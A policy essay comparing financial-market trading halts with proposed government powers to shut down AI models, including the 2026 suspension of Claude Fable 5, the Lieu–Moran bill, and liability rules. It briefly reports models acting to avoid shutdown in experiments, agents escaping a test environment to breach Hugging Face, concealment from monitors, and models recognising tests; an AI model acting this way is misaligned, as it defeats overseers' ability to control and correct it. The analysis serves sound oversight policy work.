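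The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems are especially dangerous when they are both complex and "tightly coupled". People need time to work out what has gone wrong in a complex system, and they don't have it when the system is also tightly coupled. A trading halt gives them some of that time. In *The Five-Second Pause*, Donald MacKenzie applies Perrow's theory to automated share trading, though he admits that nobody has tested it very systematically. Schwarcz (2009), in *Regulating Complexity in Financial Markets*, similarly writes that credit markets can move into a crisis, leaving little time to intervene.

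### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investment fund started a computer program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500. The fund set the program to sell at a target rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. The traders who normally buy from sellers and resell within the day never held more than about 6,000 contracts in total, far too few to absorb such a sale. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, began passing the contracts to one another. MacKenzie reports that in 14 seconds they bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading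 raised the volume, which allowed the fund's program to sell faster.

By 2:45:28 pm the price had fallen more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained. At that point the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers detected the spiral and stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall.

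The pause seems the most likely explanation for the recovery. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange and has an obvious interest in saying so, credits the pause, and MacKenzie also considers it the turning point. The recovery began before the fund's program stopped selling at 2:51, so the end of that selling did not cause it. But low prices might have attracted buyers anyway, and we cannot tell from one case what would have happened without the pause. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

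The market for individual shares did much worse. The Dow fell about 9%, just short of the 10% threshold for a halt, and the rule then in force did not allow that halt after 2:30 pm anyway. Instead, trading firms stopped one by one. Some had programmed their systems to shut down after large price moves, and at others someone pressed a stop button. MacKenzie writes that some traders feared a catastrophe they hadn't heard about, while others suspected a fault in their price data.

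Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but together they removed most of the buyers and left other people's sell orders in place. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly fell from about $40 to one cent, while shares in Sotheby's, the auction house, went from about $33 to $99,999.99. The only orders left in these shares were placeholders that official market makers had posted to meet their duty always to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades were at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme ones. A common halt would have stopped buyers and sellers together. The exchanges afterwards lowered the market-wide threshold to 7%, extended the hours in which it applies, and introduced the bands for single shares.

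### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A halt across the whole market is a poor defence against a fault inside one firm. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, installed new software in July 2012, but a technician missed one of its eight servers. That server still held an old program, unused since 2003. Knight had since moved the function that signalled to the program when an order was complete, so on 1 August the server kept sending orders to the market after they had been filled.

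The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes. The firm bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others, and it lost over $460 million. Because it was buying and selling similar amounts, there was little sign of trouble in the market as a whole.

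Knight had several chances to stop sooner. Its computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. Senior staff saw the total growing, but their monitoring tool neither displayed the limit nor raised an alarm. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause, even though it already had automatic shutdowns for some of its own trading strategies.

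The SEC's market access rule, meant to prevent this kind of failure, had been in force for more than a year. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. According to SEC staff, the checks must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to keep these controls under their direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions, so customers generally cannot switch them off.

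Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule, less than 3% of what the error had cost. The risk of such a loss was therefore a much stronger reason to install the controls than any likely fine, but it was not enough. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokerage industry's self-regulator, now recommends that firms test the controls regularly and keep evidence for the limits they choose.

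### Four halts in March 2020

The 7% halt first took effect at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March trading had been open for one second, and most companies in the index had not yet had their opening auction.

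The halts did not end the falls, and a 15-minute pause should not be expected to reverse investors' view of a pandemic. But the MWCB Working Group claims that the halts calmed trading without doing harm. All the shares in the S&P 500 were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-by-second movements in quoted prices were unusually large on those days, but after trading resumed they shrank to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release from the World Federation of Exchanges, also reports that returns stabilised on average after the halts.

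Exchanges and trading firms produced the first study and the exchanges' trade body published the second, so both sources had a stake in the findings. There is good evidence that the halt mechanism worked, since more than 9,000 securities stopped and restarted in an orderly way. It is plausible but unproven that the halts calmed the market. No one can observe the same mornings without a halt, and three of the four halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices tend to be jumpy and often settle by themselves. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022.

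### China's failed rule and the magnet effect

China introduced its own market-wide halt on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

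Many observers blamed the "magnet effect", in which people who expect a halt rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Suppose the market is down 6%, and trading will end for the day if the fall reaches 7%. An investor who needs cash today risks a night without it by waiting for a better price, so the investor sells now, which pushes the market closer to 7%. A 15-minute halt gives investors much less reason to hurry, unless a longer one is likely to follow.

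In China, the two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, and reaching the second closed the market. In October 1997, the US thresholds were less than 3 percentage points apart, and reaching the second late in the day also closed the market. SEC staff thought this might have added to the selling after the first halt. The three current US thresholds are 6 and 7 percentage points apart. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee still recommended raising the first from 7% to 10%, citing China.

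The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group rejects the idea that the market is drawn towards the 7% and 13% halt thresholds, known as the magnet effect. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07% and then rose again before reaching 7%. On 16 March it fell 12.18% but did not reach 13%. On all four halt days the index kept falling after the halt, which the group takes as a sign that the market was not drawn to 7% in particular. The one member who had also sat on the 2016 subcommittee changed his mind about the effect after seeing these figures.

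The last argument is weak because a market's fall can speed up as it nears the 7% threshold and still continue afterwards. A proper test would compare how fast prices fell as they approached a threshold with equally severe falls where no threshold was near. The March halts provide almost no data for this. Three of them followed overnight news so closely that traders had little time to anticipate a halt, so only the one on 18 March is useful. China's experience is not conclusive either, because frightened investors might have driven prices down 7% without any rule. The group draws no conclusion about the 20% threshold, where the incentive to sell early should be strongest because the market closes for the day. Until better evidence exists, it seems prudent to keep halts short and thresholds far apart.

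### Five conditions for a workable halt

These cases suggest five conditions for stopping any system that nobody fully understands, including an AI model under a shutdown order.

A trigger must be measurable at once, without first finding the cause. The S&P 500 is recalculated every second, and the exchanges prefer it to the price of any single contract because one large order can briefly distort that price and cause a false alarm. Triggers also need regular review because a threshold fixed in points becomes a smaller percentage fall as the market rises, as happened in the 1990s. Some dangers won't fit a formula, so US authorities can also halt trading at their discretion, as Shearman & Sterling's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) describes.

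A single point of control must be able to stop every part of the system. The E-mini futures contract trades on one exchange, whose computers could stop it instantly. But US share and futures markets had no automatic link between them, even in March 2020. Staff at the Chicago exchange learned of each share-market halt through a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later. By then, roughly 4,400 more contracts had been traded.

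Stopping a system must be safe for everyone who depends on it, not just for whoever stops it. An investor who cannot sell for 15 minutes still owns the shares, but a patient on a ventilator cannot wait while engineers investigate the machine. The firms that withdrew from trading in May 2010 protected themselves but left other investors with fewer parties to trade with.

People need to know in advance who will restart the system, when, and on what evidence. Since October 2020, futures trading has resumed five minutes before share trading, to give share traders a price to work from. Exchanges rehearse the process several times a year, and preparations for a 2019 test showed that their plans for reopening after a full-day closure differed. A fixed delay suits a panic, which may pass, but not a defect. Knight's server would have resumed sending faulty orders after any pause, so a halt for a defect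 should last until someone has shown that the fault is gone or safely contained.

Finally, users must have few substitutes outside the halted system, or the activity will move elsewhere. When US share trading stops, options and futures on US share indexes stop too. But these coordinated rules do not apply outside regular hours, according to *Market-wide circuit breakers*, a policy statement by the trading firm Optiver. Before three of the four halts in March 2020, E-mini futures had already fallen to their separate overnight limit of 5%, below which they could not trade. Sellers then had to look for another market or wait for regular trading to open.

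## Orders to shut down an AI model

A shutdown order, which the press calls a kill switch, can apply to an AI model at several points, so a government has to decide what should stop. The model is a file of weights that does nothing until someone loads a copy onto chips in a data centre and sends it requests. A popular model runs as many copies at once, for customers in many countries.

### What there is to switch off

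| Action | Who can do it | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| End one session | The user, the business running the software, or the developer | All other sessions, and any program an agent has already started on another machine |
| Cut off a customer or a country | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Service to everyone else, including people who disguise where they are |
| Withdraw a version | The developer and its resellers | Older versions, and the developer's own internal use |
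| Halt training | The developer, or the owner of the data centre | Models that are already finished |
| Delete the weights | Whoever holds a copy, for that copy only | Every other copy |

Most of these steps are easy to reverse. Developers save a partly trained model at intervals, so a halted training run can resume from the last saved point. But deletion is permanent once the last copy is gone, and it destroys evidence that investigators may need.

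Ending a model's session may not stop the programs it has started elsewhere. Stopping OpenAI's agents in the company's own data centre, for example, would not by itself have removed the programs they were running on Hugging Face's servers. According to a Berkeley study mentioned in TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power*, models have sometimes acted to avoid a shutdown in experiments. Shutdown controls should therefore be kept where the model cannot reach them.

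### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. It required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either of two Anthropic models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

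The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides still disagree about how serious this was, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the weakness was grave and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic called the finding narrow, and its later tests showed that several less capable models could do the same things.

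The suspension ended in stages. On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts their number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the public lost access to it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, counts 18 days because he dates the return to 30 June.

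It is hard to say how much damage this did. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) refers to a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had suddenly lost access. That does not show that patients were harmed. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have relied on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) suggests that the risk was greatest for businesses whose software adopts the latest model automatically. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government withdrew a model that hospitals had used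 for a year.

The case is better evidence about how a shutdown works in practice. A company that keeps a model's weights private can switch the model off worldwide within hours. It cannot easily do so only for users of particular nationalities, because it does not know its users' nationalities. The order may also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein warned at the time that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, and the department did not exempt Anthropic's foreign staff, even for Mythos 5, until two weeks later.

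### Export law as an improvised switch

Congress has passed no law on shutting down AI models, so the Commerce Department used export law. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it now needs a licence. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

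It is doubtful whether using a model counts as an export, because a customer abroad receives answers but never obtains the weights. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself did not treat remote use of software as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought the existing law did not cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that the order's legal backing "appears novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein finds that backing at least plausible on its face. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

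Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). By contrast, an ordinary export licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as the bureau.

### The Lieu–Moran bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July 2026. The bill would create an explicit power to order the shutdown of an AI model. Its text of 13 July covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Those companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, suspend particular accounts, cut off all users, and shut the model down.

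The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Outside tests, any of the following would count:

- A model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
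- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The Secretary would act through the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The agency would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary.

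A company that lacked the required shutdown capability could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day. A company that received an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not reply within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

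Defying an order for 19 days could cost $380 million. That might ruin a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but it is a small fraction of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May. A court injunction, which the bill also allows, is probably a stronger threat to the largest companies.

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more House bills from September. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for controlling AI agents. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act.

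### California's proposals and Anthropic's draft

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to halt training and stop every copy under their control. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

Newsom returned to the idea of a shutoff after the incidents of summer 2026 (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. In the order, he asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

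The resulting report, published in November, recommends that companies develop independently verified plans for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost reports that this power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Legislators can introduce a bill starting on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

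Anthropic has circulated its own draft legislation in Congress. TNW reported in October that the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | Trigger | Who decides | When a court becomes involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department's June letter | A security risk, with no details given | The Commerce Department | Afterwards, if someone sues |
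| Lieu–Moran bill | A covered incident has occurred | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Afterwards, if the company asks for review |
| California's November report | An emergency that the company refuses to contain | State officials | No bill yet |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | Before the model stops |

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the company if it does not comply.

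### Triggers that are too broad and too narrow

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) says it remains unclear who would use these powers, what they would stop, and when that would be justified. The Lieu–Moran bill does name the decision-maker, but its triggers are much vaguer than the 7% fall that halts trading on the US stock market.

An official cannot directly observe whether a model has "a goal that its developer did not intend". Taken literally, the phrase covers an agent that deletes a file to finish a task faster. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should prevent a shutdown over something so trivial but leaves the Secretary to decide the actual threshold. The figure of $100 million in damage is more precise, though the damage could take months to calculate.

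The bill may not cover the kind of event that prompted it, because it makes an exception for tests. The breach of Hugging Face began during a test of hacking ability. The bill excepts "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, but defines it as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models had left. It also excepts "other structured testing" without defining the term, so OpenAI could argue that this exception covers the breach. Congress could remove the doubt by excepting only events whose effects stay inside the test.

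The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either, because a weakness in a model's safeguards does not count as an incident until it leads to serious harm. A government that learns of a dangerous weakness has good reason to act before anyone exploits it. Anthropic and several partners have proposed a scale that would rate such weaknesses by how much ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of task this applies to, how much work an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. An agreed score would be a better trigger for an order than an official's general impression, if someone other than the companies also scored the weaknesses.

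### Harm that arrives before the order

Even with a clear trigger, a shutdown order may come too late. Knight Capital's losses built up in about 45 minutes, less time than Anthropic had to comply with the June letter. Under the Lieu–Moran bill, the Secretary would have to learn of an incident, establish that it qualified, and consult two other officials before issuing an order.

The Secretary would also need to know which company to send the order to. For five days after Hugging Face announced the July attack, nobody publicly identified the models responsible.

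Failures that unfold in minutes need automatic stops inside the company. A program outside the model could end a session when an agent connects to an address outside its approved list, or when all copies together exceed a spending cap. A regulator could require such stops and test them without warning. Government orders are better suited to dangers that develop over days and to companies that will not act. This is roughly the role California's panel envisions for them.

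### Reaching every copy

Models whose weights the developer keeps private come closest to having a single point of control, but other companies may also provide access to them. Anthropic, for example, also sells its models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and had to restore access there separately after the June suspension. An order should therefore name the resellers as well as the developer. A customer's software may also use a model indirectly, through another company's product or an automatic fallback, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to search for these hidden connections.

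A US company has to obey a US order wherever its machines are, so servers in other countries are less of an obstacle than they may seem. Orders are harder to enforce against foreign developers. The US government can stop them from selling a model to Americans, but it cannot make a company in Beijing switch the model off.

The Lieu–Moran bill applies to companies that make "such technology" available to others. It is unclear whether it also covers models that those companies use only internally, such as the one OpenAI mainly blamed for the Hugging Face breach. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention halting training.

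A mechanism that stops every copy of a model at once can itself be dangerous, because someone who forged an order or took over the mechanism could cut off every customer in one step. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* takes this reasonable worry to an extreme. Companies could guard against such misuse by verifying each order through a separate channel and requiring two employees to carry it out.

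### Hospitals and businesses that depend on a model

Most investors can safely wait out a trading halt, but some users of AI cannot safely wait out a shutdown. The danger depends on the task. A shutdown would be a nuisance for a hospital that uses a model to summarise meetings, but if the model checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, errors may get through until staff go back to checking another way.

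Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers. Marc Warner, Accenture's chief technology officer, said that almost nobody had taken seriously the possibility that the United States could cut off access, and that European businesses had no ready alternative (Birchall, 2026, *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’*).

The Lieu–Moran bill would have officials consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and it suggests moving users to a backup or an earlier version. This was possible in June because the older models remained available, but an older model would not help if the whole model family shared the fault. Switching to another company's model also takes preparation. A hospital, for example, has to check that the replacement is accurate enough for the task and that the law allows the hospital to send patients' data to that company.

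Regulators could require essential services to keep a fallback ready, such as a second model or a manual procedure, and to practise using it, as exchanges practise reopening after a halt. They could also list in advance the users who would keep access during a shutdown. The Commerce Department in effect created such a list for Mythos 5, but only after two weeks. Such exemptions make sense when the danger comes from malicious users, but they are much riskier when the model itself is misbehaving, because an exempt hospital's copy has the same weights as all the others.

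### Deciding when the model may return

The June letter lacked a detailed explanation of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out with the government what would end the suspension while its customers waited. They agreed on the new filter. Anthropic reports that the filter blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also leads to more refusals of harmless requests, and that a federal testing centre examined the safeguards.

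An earlier case in Italy shows that a regulator can set clearer terms. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. In April the authority published a list of the changes it required, so both the company and the public could see what would end the ban. OpenAI made enough of the changes for the service to return on 28 April. The dispute concerned privacy rather than catastrophic risk.

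The Lieu–Moran bill does not limit how long an order lasts or specify what evidence would end it, so a company could remain under an order indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted it or a court intervened.

Proving that a model has been repaired is fairly simple when the fault was a gap in a filter, because testers can try the same technique again. It is much harder when the model has pursued aims of its own and nobody knows why. A retrained model may pass every test and still misbehave in use, especially if it recognises the tests. The safest way to return a model to service would be in stages, starting with fewer permissions and a small group of users, and expanding both as evidence accumulates.

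### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A shutdown achieves little if people can get the same abilities elsewhere. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could reproduce the results in the Amazon report that had led to the June order. If so, the order denied Fable 5's users abilities they could still get from a foreign competitor. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools that could bypass the 2023 ban.

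Open-weight models are the hardest to shut down. If each weight takes up half a byte, a model with a trillion weights is a file of about 500 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive disk and can be transferred in a little over an hour on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The developer does not know how many copies exist or who has them, and the model can run without any connection to the developer. Withdrawing the licence stops only users who choose to comply. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards by training the model further.

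A government still has some influence over such models. Running a very large one requires expensive chips, so most people use it through a cloud company, which the government can order to shut it down. Websites that distribute the weights can remove them. These measures would reduce casual use, but they would not stop a foreign government or a well-funded criminal group that already had the weights.

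The Lieu–Moran bill does little about this problem. It would have officials consider how a company makes its weights available, but it covers only companies with large revenues from models they offer to others, and it exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use. Officials and AI companies have discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models, according to a news article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A ban would restrain law-abiding American businesses long before it restrained the people most likely to misuse a model. A shutdown power could have much effect on these models only before their weights are published.

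Using the power also encourages people to find substitutes. After the June suspension, politicians in France, Germany and Finland called for Europe to rely less on American AI. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that acting alone might give the United States more leverage in the short term but lead allies to reduce their dependence later. Later shutdowns may therefore affect fewer users.

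### Who should hold the power

Companies can already stop their own models, and they usually know first when something is wrong. But a company has reason to delay, because withdrawing its best model may lose it customers to a rival, while much of the harm from leaving the model running falls on others. OpenAI's staff saw a warning in June and let the test continue. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down.

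The June case also shows why people fear giving a government the power to order shutdowns. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. President Trump had called the company a "Radical Left AI company", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting Anthropic.

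This evidence does not prove that the order was retaliation. Kessler said it rested on an evaluation of the risks, and the government lifted it in less than three weeks. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) thinks the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern and rejects the idea that it was a deliberate move against Europe. But the government acted by private letter and did not publish its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified or vindictive.

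The threat of an order can be effective on its own. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government their models before release. After the suspension, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. According to Mayer Brown, on the day Mythos 5 partly returned, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

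Without a dedicated statute, the government would therefore still have the power to shut down AI models, but officials would have to improvise with laws written for other purposes, which contain few of the protections such a statute could provide. That is the best argument for passing one, even for people who distrust the present administration. Anthropic itself agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair process set out in law.

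Its draft would give companies strong protection, perhaps too strong. While the model kept running, the government would have to prove that a system nobody can fully explain was about to cause a catastrophe, and the company would hold most of the evidence. The Lieu–Moran bill gives companies too little protection, because the model must stop at once and the order never has to end.

Securities law offers a compromise. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares on its own authority, but only for up to ten business days. It once kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year through successive orders, but in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that it could not keep renewing a suspension on the same grounds. A law on AI could similarly let an agency stop a model immediately for ten days, but require the agency to publish its reasons, with dangerous details removed, and persuade a court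 before extending the order. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the June suspension in court by 22 June or let Fable 5 return more than a week earlier than it did.

The law should also make officials consider narrower measures before ordering a shutdown. Rasser argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies between inaction and a shutdown. The Lieu–Moran bill lists several, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. Anthropic's eventual fix was also narrower than a shutdown. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the request now goes to an older model. A temporary order to send all cybersecurity requests to that model might have contained the risk from the first evening and kept Fable 5 available for everything else.

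## Liability for harm

Liability law makes whoever caused harm compensate the people who suffered it, whereas a shutdown order can only prevent further harm. Liability also regulates without inspection, because a developer that expects a serious failure to cost it $10 million has a reason to prevent one even if no official ever examines its product. The developer can also choose the cheapest way to prevent it.

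Some evidence suggests that people take more care when they may have to pay for harm. In the 1970s several US states adopted no-fault car insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurers and have less right to sue. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated that this reduction in liability raised traffic deaths by about 6%. But when the economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed research on cars, small aircraft and vaccines in 2010, they found no clear sign that lawsuits had made these products safer. The makers already faced strict regulation and had reputations to protect, so lawsuits may matter more for AI, where regulation is newer.

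### What a court has to know under negligence

Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The best-known test comes from a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944 and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand compared the cost of keeping an attendant on board with the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss. An owner who omits the precaution is negligent if it costs less than that product. Strictly, the test should count only the reduction in probability that the precaution would achieve, since an attendant cannot prevent every accident.

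Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the idea more generally. A firm spends *x* on care, and an accident causing harm *h* then happens with probability *p*(*x*). Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* is as small as possible. Suppose a company runs an AI agent that could cause a $10 million accident:

| Yearly spending on monitoring | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
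|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| $300,000 | 1.5% | $150,000 | $450,000 |

Spending $100,000 on monitoring is best. Under strict liability the company pays for both the monitoring and the harm, so it chooses that amount. Under negligence, a court that knows these figures will require the same amount, and the company will comply because spending nothing would expose it to $500,000 in expected damages. But the court needs the second column to set this standard, whereas under strict liability it only has to observe the harm.

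Opacity makes it hard to judge how much a precaution would have reduced the risk of harm. Hand could picture what an attendant would have done on the barge. If a chatbot persuades someone to stop taking a heart medicine, the person's lawyer may argue that the developer should have trained the model differently, added a filter or tested for longer. But nobody can trace why the model gave that advice, so experts can only estimate how much each step would have helped. Shavell notes that when courts misjudge care, firms may take too little, or take too much to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

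The difficulty is much smaller for precautions outside the model. A court could consider whether OpenAI should have stopped its test after the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face breach without having to establish why the agents broke in. The fact that other developers run similar tests would not settle the question. In 1932 Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

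Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main basis for claims against developers but wants courts to adapt it. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. He thinks the child's family could probably find other evidence, but the expense would lower the settlement they could obtain and might deter them from suing. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window, because this seldom happens unless someone has been careless. Terrible advice from a model is less clearly a sign of carelessness, so the rule is fair only for behaviour that a careful developer could reliably prevent.

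Ramakrishnan also points out that negligence law protects people from physical injury but covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, a gap that better evidence would not close. A customer defrauded by a company's AI sales agent might therefore have no negligence claim against the developer, however careless the developer was. He would extend the developer's duty to cover model behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it.

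### Strict liability and proof of cause

Someone who blasts rock with dynamite has to pay for injuries the blast causes, even after taking every reasonable precaution. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes applying the same rule to frontier AI, because developing it can create large risks even when the developer is careful.

Strict liability also affects whether a company runs a system at all. Suppose the agent in the table earns $250,000 a year. After spending $100,000 on monitoring, the company keeps $150,000, but the agent still causes $200,000 of expected harm. Under negligence the company owes nothing for that harm and keeps running the agent. Under strict liability it would lose $50,000 a year, so it would stop. That is the right result if the earnings reflect the agent's whole benefit to society.

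Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers often collect only part of the value their models create. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The rule would make the developer pay for the theft, even though the same lessons helped many honest students and the developer collected only part of that benefit. He thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. A narrower rule could meet much of the objection by applying strict liability when a model acts beyond its instructions and negligence when a person misuses it.

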